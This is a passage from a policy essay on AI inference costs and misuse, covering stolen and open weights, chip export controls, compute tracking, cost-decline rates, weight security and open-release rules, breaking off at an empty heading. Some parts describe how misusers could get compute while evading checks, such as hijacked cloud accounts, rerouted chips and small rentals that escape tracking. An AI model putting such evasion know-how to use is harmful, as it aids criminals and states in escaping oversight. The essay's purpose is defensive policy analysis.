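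Inference scaling undermines plans to rely on free model weights. If good answers need a great deal of computing each time, a country with the weights but no large data centres can't get those answers from them. Leicht thinks Europe could have built enough capacity to run the older type of model but not the new type. He adds that a country can't stockpile AI work as it can oil, so it depends on uninterrupted access to chips.

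A country of 10 million people that wanted four 5,000-token answers per person every day would need about 2.3 million tokens a second. At the 7,300 tokens a second per chip that NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek R1, that would take about 320 chips, which rent for about $11 million a year at $4 an hour each. If each answer took 100 times as many tokens, the country would need about 32,000 chips, at $1.1 billion a year. Real needs would be higher in both cases, because demand has peaks and few operators match NVIDIA's speeds.

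Leicht's argument about reserves seems too strong to me. A country can't store answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet, but it can stockpile chips. Those chips keep working for years after a supplier cuts the country off, although they fall behind newer ones. His argument applies best to a country that rents all its computing abroad.

It is also weak evidence about misuse by small states. In a country of 10 million people, a government that wants help with a weapons programme or a hacking campaign needs computing for only a few hundred specialists. At the rates in the earlier surveillance example, reading the messages of all 10 million would cost about $14 million a year. A small dictatorship could therefore find free weights useful for repression even if they did little for its economy.

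### Major powers

Money hardly limits any single operation by a major power, and the number of chips matters more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 of the $10 million operations a year, and RAND notes that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that national power will depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. On their view, a state that steals the best model but has a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI workers.

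Others put much more weight on the theft itself. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, warned five American AI companies by letter that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters, in French translation).

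A billion dollars would rent about 28,500 B200 chips for a year. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's 30,000 research agents need 5,900 chips to hold their working memory, though an unskilled operator might use 120,000. A major state with good engineers could therefore afford the agents. But the chips for them, and for the accompanying experiments and training, would have to come from the state's own AI companies, which could no longer use them for their own work. Computing does look like the main limit for a state that wants to overtake the country it stole from.

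The limit does little to protect against other uses. Breaking into 1,000 weakly defended networks would cost about $700,000 by the earlier estimate, or 0.07% of a billion-dollar budget. Stolen weights may also weaken the limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the technical improvements behind them, and a state could use those to make its own models cheaper to run.

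### How misusers get chips, and what checks them

A misuser can own chips, rent them or use somebody else's without permission.

Owned equipment gives the most privacy, and it does not have to be new or specialised. Ten old second-hand chips would provide enough computing power for any one of Puri's fraud and propaganda campaigns, and the $20,000 server in the earlier examples needs no AI chip.

Export controls are the main legal limit on who can own advanced AI chips. The US has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a facility in Singapore could buy chips under a valid licence and illegally reroute them to China. Stricter enforcement could make this harder for states that need thousands of chips, but it would not stop a criminal in a country where anyone can buy them.

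Renting chips is quicker than buying them, but a cloud company sees the customer's name, payment details and number of chips, and it can cap what a new customer may rent. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Hendrycks and colleagues list checking customers' identities among the problems that have no neat technical solution, because people adapt to each new check. Renting four chips for a weekend costs $768, and the order looks like one from any small software company.

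For years, some criminals have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, leaving the account holders with the bill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts rated attacks through exposed credentials, such as passwords left in public code, as feasible even for amateurs. Those ratings concerned the theft of AI research methods, but a leaked cloud password is no harder to use for other purposes.

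A hijacked account removes the cost barrier for as long as it lasts. Forty chips run up a bill of $3,840 a day, which the owner will probably notice soon. Four chips cost $384 a day, which might go unnoticed for longer at a large company. Hijacked accounts therefore suit short jobs much better than a campaign of several months.

Checks on who runs open models were still weak in late 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include a section on finding out which models are running. If the government has trouble tracing the open models that ordinary businesses use, it will have more trouble tracing those that people deliberately hide.

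The US has also applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026), it lifted its controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. Such controls work only if the developer can grant or refuse access, so they can't stop a thief who already has a copy from using it.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

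Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much tighter system called compute security. Its main goal is to track advanced AI chips and keep them away from terrorists and rogue states, as governments do with enriched uranium.

The case for tracking AI chips starts from the claim that computing largely determines what an AI system can do. The evidence cited is a correlation of over 95% between the computing used and a model's score on standard benchmarks, and a steady relationship that has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Chips are physical objects that have to be in one place, while algorithms and data can be copied. Few companies can make chips good enough for frontier models, and most of the chips are in large data centres. Governments already track uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and could follow that model for chips.

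Anyone selling high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, with help from tamper-evident cameras. They would also supervise the disposal of old chips to stop people from declaring working ones broken and reselling them.

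A chip can estimate its location by timing signals to several known points, accurately enough to identify the country, and could shut down if it isn't allowed there. It could also require regular renewal of a digital licence, or block connections to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not end smuggling. They think even China might cooperate out of self-interest, and compare this with the American programme that helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

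The proposal applies well to the largest kinds of misuse, because a state can't easily hide tens of thousands of chips and would struggle to replace them if its suppliers stopped selling. I think the comparison with uranium is weak for misuse that needs only one server.

The evidence about computing power and model ability mainly concerns training, which the developer has already paid for. Restricting chips therefore limits someone who holds the finished weights only to the extent that running the model takes a lot of computing power.

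A misuser with a tenth of the chips can usually get the same answers by waiting ten times longer. Nuclear material is different. Inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and a group with a tenth of that can't make even a small one. The nearest equivalent to the 25 kilograms is the minimum hardware needed to run a model. For Large 4, that is four B200 chips, or no AI chips at all for someone willing to use a slow server.

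Even small gaps in chip tracking matter. If a tracking system covered five million chips and accounted for 99.99% of them, the missing 500 would be enough to run 125 private copies of Large 4.

The proposed detection methods are also suited to large sites. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily spot undeclared data centres, but a server with eight B200 chips draws at most about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Checking which country a chip is in would not expose a terrorist cell that rents chips, or buys them legally, in the country where it is based.

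Limits on connecting chips could help against groups with a few servers. A model that needs forty chips has to be spread over five eight-chip servers. If the chips could connect only to approved chips, a gang with five smuggled servers might be unable to run the model at a useful speed. This would help only if frontier models stay too large for one server, and quantisation reduces the memory they need.

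Besides controls on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues call for better protection of weights and safeguards against malicious use. Preventing misuse that needs only one server depends almost entirely on the last two.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No AI company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that hackers or a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. The known losses are leaks, and RAND counted at least one, arguably two, that irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time. It cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

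Alper reports that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Some rivals may not need the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a form of distillation. The House committee's report also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights, so some of the extracted abilities end up in models that anyone can rent by the token. A lone criminal could use those models without stealing anything or buying a chip.

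The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. A state that stole a model would want to keep using it quietly, and the company it stole from might not know about the theft.

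## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A price of $10,000 an hour stops a criminal group from using an AI system only until someone finds a cheaper way to do the same work. Cheaper chips, better algorithms, smaller models that match older large ones, and distillation all lower the cost. Some of these savings help even a thief stuck with one stolen model, while others help only people who can switch to a newer one.

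### Where the savings come from

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, a growth factor of 1.4 a year. Chips built for the lower-precision numbers that quantisation relies on gave a further gain of up to tenfold.

Better algorithms seem to lower the cost more than cheaper hardware does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the open-weight models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. The paper looked at open models separately because anyone can host them, so competition should keep their price close to the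 cost of running them. Hardware got 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). That leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation.

Competition explains part of the rest. The cost of a given score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by a factor of 11.7 a year when closed models were included, and by 4.7 for open models alone. Gundlach and colleagues think providers of closed models were also cutting their profit margins, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that falling markups can account for part of a measured price drop. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own machine doesn't pay that margin, so cutting it doesn't lower their costs.

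The models needed for a given capability also get smaller and use fewer tokens. Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% right in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

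Distillation moves the cost of long reasoning from every use to one round of training. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, distillation lets compact models reproduce some abilities of much larger ones. A small model trained this way mostly learns the kinds of work its training questions covered.

If the large model writes a million answers of 5,000 tokens each to train the small one, the 5 billion tokens would cost $10,500 at Mistral's price for Large 4. At 100 times that price, they would cost about $1 million, the whole budget of RAND's crime group. Distillation only makes sense for someone who wants more than a million answers afterwards, so a person with a few hundred dangerous questions would never do it. But a developer with millions of customers has good reason to distil, and if it publishes the small model, that person benefits without paying for the distillation.

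Most of these savings come from newer models replacing older ones, so a thief who has one set of weights and no access to newer ones misses them. The stolen copy gets cheaper to run only as chips and the software that runs models improve. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. List prices can differ from costs, but even if the thief's costs fell 30% a year with the price of chips, a hundredfold drop would take 13 years.

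### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe how falling costs affect groups with different budgets. Their model covers training costs, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running an AI model.

The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time. Training a program to classify images in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so a task that had needed a laboratory's funding came within a student's budget. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys a better model over time. Someone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better classifier than the one from 2017.

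Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups that each keep their spending constant: large investors who push the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very small ones. The large investors are the first to reach a dangerous capability X. Efficiency improvements later let the companies reach X too, but by then the large investors have a more dangerous capability, Y. Eventually individuals reach X as well.

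Suppose a capability costs $10,000 an hour to run at first and the cost falls tenfold each year. A group that can pay $100 an hour must wait two years for it, and a person who can pay $1 an hour must wait four. A developer that can afford $10,000 an hour throughout has the capability from the start and moves on to better systems while the others wait.

Their simplified model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. That assumption does not hold when weights are leaked or published, because a small group can then skip the training cost and has to wait only until it can afford to run the model.

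The access effect means that keeping a model closed delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it, since others will eventually train their own models. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide reproduction a critical period, and they expect it to be short. They want governments to use this period to build defences, and in some cases to lengthen it by limiting irresponsible groups' access to computing power.

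The performance effect helps defenders. The richest developers usually find a new danger before anybody else can exploit it, so they can warn governments and build defensive tools on better models than the attackers have. Governments can also concentrate their oversight on a handful of companies. Small specialised models are an exception, because they could give a group with little money a dangerous capability with little delay. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, which came out in the same year.

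### Why the measured rates disagree

Published estimates of the yearly fall run from 1.07 times to 900 times, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

The highest estimates of the rate of decline come from token prices. Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of later models that matched those scores. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the score, and by a factor of 40 per year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. The fastest drops were in the most recent year of data, and Epoch was less sure that they would last.

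A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more per question, because it writes many more tokens before answering. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying each model's tokens by its prices, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Their data covered almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch's. It also started later, in April 2024, and so left out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

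Even within their data, the rate varied a lot. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA scores, but only 1.7 for the lowest. They had just 13 suitable data points for SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. They estimated that the cost there fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the 90% confidence interval ran from a modest price rise to a 32-fold fall.

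In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 13 each year. Its researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and puzzle games, and for each score identified the cheapest model that could reach it, counting all the tokens used. In their most striking example, reported by Clubic, OpenAI's o3 reached a given score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question in spring 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

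Zhu estimated a single ability score for each of 782 models from thousands of benchmark results, then used a regression to find how list prices changed from month to month at constant ability. The price per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 10% to 59%). This rate covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would never choose. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price fell 37% a year for a middling level and 57% for a higher one. All three rates are far slower than Epoch's estimate, though Zhu notes that the two studies cover different periods and levels of ability.

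Zhu's rate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks behind the ability scores showed signs that newer models had trained on the test questions. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated yearly fall from 40% to about 29%, with an interval that included no fall.

The price per completed task is closest to what a misuser pays, but Zhu's data can't show whether it rose or fell. The November 2026 revision of the paper therefore withdraws an earlier result about this price. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's study, so they don't contradict the thirteenfold figure.

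A misuser with one known task would look for the cheapest model that can do it, so Epoch's 13 and the MIT team's 5 to 10 are better guides than Zhu's average. Those figures may still overstate how fast criminal tasks get cheaper. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes Epoch's warning that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. A task that developers train for will get cheaper faster than one they ignore or try to block. The cost of help with hacking probably falls at a rate in between, because hacking draws on the programming skills that developers work hardest to improve.

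### The price of a puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 shows how far a price can drop when a test attracts attention. Each of its puzzles gives a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, which did far better on the test than any earlier model, but the high-compute version cost about $3,000 per task, according to Gundlach and colleagues. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per task, a result that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified.

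The cost fell by a factor of about 5,800 in roughly 15 months, or about 1,000-fold per year. This rate is a poor basis for planning because OpenAI was demonstrating the best score it could get, with little regard to cost, so the starting price was far above what the puzzles required. Other developers then had more than a year to work on a famous test.

The o3 case is still a useful warning about first prices. If a company announces a human-level system that costs $10,000 an hour, part of that cost may be there only because, as with o3's $3,000 demonstration, nobody has yet tried to reduce it. A misuser might then wait much less time for the cost to fall than the average rates suggest.

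### Open models and home computers

These falling prices are mostly for services that developers supervise. A misuser who wants to avoid supervision needs a model with downloadable weights, and such models are released later than closed models of similar capability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

The lag depends on the task. In AISI's hacking tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but further behind on the long network attack. An average over benchmarks therefore probably understates the lag for long, difficult tasks.

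When Gundlach and colleagues plotted GPQA scores against cost in November 2025, open models offered much of the best value at low and moderate prices, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

A given capability takes longer to reach home computers, because the model has to fit in the memory of a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on one trailed the frontier by a year or less. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make it fairly simple to run compressed models on an ordinary computer (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). In February 2026 the Chinese Qwen3.5 family came out with small versions and official instructions for running them locally.

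A cost barrier could last longer than the estimated lag of a year or less. That estimate comes from benchmarks such as multiple-choice science questions, on which small models do well, and from a period when a frontier model's answer to such a question cost cents. If the first human-level systems need thousands of dollars of computing per task, home computers could take several years to catch up.

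### Years until a misuser can pay

A simple formula gives the length of the wait. If a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor f each year, it costs C ÷ f^t after t years. It becomes affordable when that equals the misuser's budget, so

years until affordable = log(cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly fall).

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter as long as it is the same in both places. The table gives the wait in years when the capability costs 10, 100 or 10,000 times the budget.

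| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | 10 times the budget | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 times | Cheaper chips alone | 6.5 | 13 | 26 |
| 1.7 times | Zhu's average token price at equal ability | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 times | Low end of the MIT estimate | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | High end of the MIT estimate | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 times | Epoch's cost for a fixed score | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
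| 50 times | A rate within Epoch's range for token prices | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A lone professional with $10,000 who wants 100 hours on Ord's $10,000-an-hour system would need $1 million, 100 times the budget. At the MIT rates, the price would fall to $10,000 in two to three years. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. Someone with $500 would also have to wait two to three years to afford it.

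How long an actor must wait to afford a system depends much more on how fast its cost falls than on its starting cost. If the cost falls tenfold each year, making the system ten times as expensive adds only one year to the wait, and even a ten-thousandfold gap between cost and budget closes in four years.

The decline slows over time, however. In Epoch's 2026 data, the cost of achieving a given score fell on average 66% a quarter just after the score was first reached and 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Over a full year, those rates would cut the cost by factors of about 75 and 5. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that a company with a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up.

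If the decline slows evenly from the first rate to the second over two years and then continues at the second, the cost falls 100-fold in about 1.4 years and 10,000-fold in about 4.2 years. If the cost instead falls 13-fold every year, these falls take 1.8 and 3.6 years. So moderate cost barriers may disappear sooner than the table shows, and very high ones may last longer.

For someone who will use only open weights, the MIT team's rate for open models, a 4.6-fold fall in cost each year, is the better one to use. At that rate, a hundredfold cost gap closes in about three years.

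Costs also fall less evenly than the formula implies. In Zhu's index, half of the decline between January 2025 and July 2026 happened in two months, when cheap new models came on the market, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A cost barrier can therefore last for half a year and then fail within weeks of a single model's release.

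### The newest capabilities get more expensive

The cost of any fixed capability falls, but the cost of the best available capability has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the current top-scoring model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. The range is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

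Someone with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind the frontier. If the cost of the newest capability grows by a factor g each year, then each year of frontier progress takes

1 + log(g) ÷ log(f)

years to reach them. With g at 3 and f at 10, a year of progress takes about a year and a half to arrive. With g at 18 and f at 5, it takes about 2.8 years.

The direct evidence is mixed. On GPQA, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. On the mathematics and software tests, the best models improved only 14% and 12% faster, respectively, than models did after a similar adjustment for cost. The software sample was small, but it suggests that a tight budget is less of a handicap in programming, the tested skill closest to hacking.

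### Whether an old capability stays dangerous

By the time a misuser can afford a capability, defenders will usually have a better one. The old capability may still be dangerous, depending on the kind of harm.

In computer security, defenders can benefit a lot from having better models before attackers do. If a two-year-old model can find a flaw, the software's owner could have used that model to find and fix it two years ago. Pilz and colleagues add that large developers can run many more copies of their models than an attacker can, which would help defenders even if both sides' models were equally good. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and many organisations run old software for years. Defensive systems may also need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a person's approval, which carries its own risks.

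Fraud and propaganda are harder to predict. A better model can filter email, but it can protect someone from a cloned voice on the phone only by listening to the call, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring private communications raises privacy problems. There is probably also a limit to how convincing a short message can be. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar limit for programs that read handwritten digits, which reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. If fake messages are close to their limit, cheap models will soon write them about as well as the most expensive ones.

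In biology, having better AI may not help defenders much. Instructions good enough to get a competent person through a difficult laboratory step will still be good enough in five years, however much other models improve. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. High inference cost therefore gives defenders a few years to put other obstacles in place, such as controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders, which work just as well once inference costs almost nothing.

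Defenders have the largest lead over individuals and small groups, and a much smaller one over an authoritarian state or an irresponsible company that can afford models close to the frontier. When a government uses AI to watch its own population, the defenders are the citizens, and the government's two-year-old model may be better than anything they can use to protect themselves.

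## What running costs imply for weight security and open release

A cost barrier that lasts only a few years can still affect decisions companies and governments make now. Someone who accepts the cost argument might conclude that companies can spend less on guarding weights, that developers can safely publish stronger models, or that lawmakers can wait to address misuse.

### Guarding the weights

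Ord thinks weight theft would matter less because a thief would avoid the training cost but still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model.

Comparing running costs with training costs assumes a thief who would otherwise have trained the same model. A rival AI company might have done so, but a criminal group could never pay for a frontier training run, and its only alternative to stealing the model is to do without. If the group spends $500,000 running a model that cost $1 billion to train, it gains an ability it could not otherwise have had. The main reason to guard weights is the harm a thief could do with them, and that harm doesn't depend on how much the thief saves.

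In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a post written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, Miles Brundage makes a case for guarding weights that doesn't depend on running costs. "Security doomer" is his half-joking name for someone who thinks companies can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much. He concedes that an attacker needs only one way in, and that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none can accept security measures that halve the speed of its research.

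Brundage proposes protecting fewer things. Algorithmic ideas are hard to keep secret, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to guard because they are large (a few terabytes for a trillion-parameter model) and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even the company's own researchers mostly need to send the model questions and get answers.

In the system he sketches, guards protect the data centre and several people must approve any transfer of weights out of it. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit. He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which billions of people rely on but very few can access.

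The comparison makes the plan look a little better than it is, because a private key is tiny and can stay in a vault, while a popular model's weights must be loaded into the memory of thousands of working chips. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it, does not yet scale to full-size models and needs much more testing. He wants governments and charities to fund that work, along with shared designs that small companies can copy.

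He also considers the objection that a rival can train on a model's outputs instead of stealing the model. He thinks people overstate how well this works, because DeepSeek's R1, even if it learned from OpenAI's o1, fell short of OpenAI's best models.

Brundage and Ord can both be right. Suppose a theft would cause $10 billion of harm if the model were cheap to run, and high running costs prevent 90% of it, leaving $1 billion. A security programme that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points would still prevent $200 million of expected harm. High running costs lower the amount worth spending on security, but for the most dangerous models that amount is still large.

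### A smaller file is easier to steal

Inference scaling may also make weights harder to protect. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online post, discusses upload limits, a proposed defence that caps how much data can leave the data centre storing the weights. A model that gets its ability from long reasoning may be a smaller file, as Kidd noted, so the same protection requires a lower limit, which is harder to enforce.

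If a limit lets a thief copy at most 10 GB a day, a 6 TB file would take 600 days, by which time the model would be well out of date. Mistral Large 4's 610 GB file would take 61 days. Compression can make theft easier still.

A model that is expensive to run but easy to copy is a good target for a state, because a state can afford to run it and its main difficulty is stealing the weights unnoticed.

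Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can stop the strongest states from stealing weights. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese citizens, and that security clearance would be hard to obtain for many more. Dismissing them would send talent abroad, and moving the rest to an isolated site would slow the work. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to publish weights for ideological reasons. Their proposals include limiting access to staff who need it, allowing stricter background checks, and getting security agencies to share what they know about hackers' methods. They also suggest that companies announce hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they exist, so that a thief can't trust the stolen copy.

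Brundage aims higher, at least for the few most capable models. The cost argument doesn't settle this disagreement. A major state can pay to run the models it steals, so running costs limit only its largest projects. If an insider publishes the weights, the people who download them pay the running costs, and one person willing to pay might be enough to cause serious harm.

### Who gains from an expensive open model

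High running costs may reduce the benefits of open weights more than the risks, because most legitimate use is high-volume while some of the worst misuse is low-volume.

Suppose an open model can answer hard medical and biological questions, but each answer costs $100 to generate. A hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day would pay $36.5 million a year, so it probably wouldn't use the model. Someone with 20 questions about a pathogen would pay $2,000. The high price removes most of the benefit but almost none of that risk. It helps the case for publishing a model only if the main danger requires running many copies, as in long attacks on many networks, and a cheaper model can't do the same job.

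### A red line for virology

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement to prohibit publishing the weights of any model above certain capability thresholds, such as expert-level skill in virology. They argue that even rival countries share an interest in this, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention, because a pathogen can spread out of its maker's control. They think publishing weights that could help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than states to use biological weapons.

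The proposed rule makes no allowance for running costs, which is sensible when a few answers may be enough to cause the harm. But it is hard to decide when a model has reached the rule's threshold. In Reflection AI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, all 13 open-weight models beat the median expert, so by that measure developers passed the threshold some time ago. Yet in the Boston laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. An agreement would have to specify the test, the kind of person using the model, and the amount of computing that person can buy. China would also need to join, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models.

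### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that each model's openness should depend on how well its developer has demonstrated that it is safe. It rejects a choice between fully open and fully closed models.

Most models would stay open under this approach. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would let only verified researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

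One complaint about current practice is that each company decides alone whether to release its model weights. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but the case shows that one company's caution has little effect if another publishes a similar model.

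Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. Meta's LLaMA leaked from such a scheme, and a single leak makes a model available to everyone. Sandboxes avoid this problem, and high running costs make them more attractive. A university department that can't afford the chips for an expensive model would need someone else to run it anyway, so it loses less by not having the weights.

### The case against restriction

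Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access may only move the risk elsewhere. Few countries can train a frontier model. Only 39 host a public cloud region, and 30 of those offer AI chips. Open weights let countries that can't train a frontier model adapt one on their own machines. If governments restrict open weights and offer no supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use informal channels, foreign cloud services, and providers outside Western regulation, where officials can see less of what they do.

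His evidence for this shift comes mainly from other kinds of restriction. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips in eight months. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases show people getting around bans on things that already exist elsewhere. But users can't get a model that no one has published or leaked through another channel, so they have to settle for the best available substitute.

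The effect of a restriction depends on how quickly a substitute appears. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so one country acting alone might gain no more than a matter of months. An agreement that covered the main developers would gain more time.

Gomes would instead build safeguards into new chips. The chips would produce tamper-resistant records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in regularly with an oversight body. He concedes that older chips without these features would keep working for years. Someone with one old server and a downloaded model would escape this scheme, just as they would escape chip tracking.

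High running costs would also weaken Gomes's case for open weights. Countries with few chips benefit from models that run on ordinary servers, and an open model that needs a large cluster for each good answer would be of little use to them. But he expects costs to keep falling, which he considers a reason to regulate sooner, since cheap models are easier to alter and run without supervision.

### Laws that outlast the expense

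Leicht agrees in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that lawmakers should not relax. He expects opponents of regulation to cite high running costs as a reason to leave misuse out of new laws. A state legislature might give open models a broad exemption in a law meant for risks several years away. He doubts that legislators would amend the law in time once costs had fallen. He points to the coalition, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that helped defeat SB-1047, a California AI safety bill.

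At the rate measured for open models, a hundredfold cost gap closes in about three years. Suppose a law exempts some models on the assumption that they are too expensive to misuse. If the law takes a year to pass and another to come into force, that assumption would hold for only about one year after the law took effect. A legislature could reduce the problem by giving the exemption an expiry date or by requiring a regulator to measure the cost of dangerous abilities each year.

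Leicht has the opposite worry about governments that take misuse seriously. If every top-quality answer has to come from one of a few large clusters, a government that controls the clusters can control who gets them. Surveillance becomes easier, and more tempting because it might prevent misuse for a while. Later, when people can run strong models elsewhere, the government will probably still have its powers, since governments seldom give them up.

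Ord expects computing to spread out instead. Training works best when the chips are in one place, but a company can answer users' questions from many smaller sites. He therefore thinks inference scaling will make it harder to oversee AI by watching the largest data centres. Hardware requirements support his view, at least for current open models, because four rented chips can run Mistral Large 4. A government that monitored only the biggest clusters would mostly be watching ordinary customers and would miss a careful misuser who rented a few chips elsewhere.

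### What current rules count

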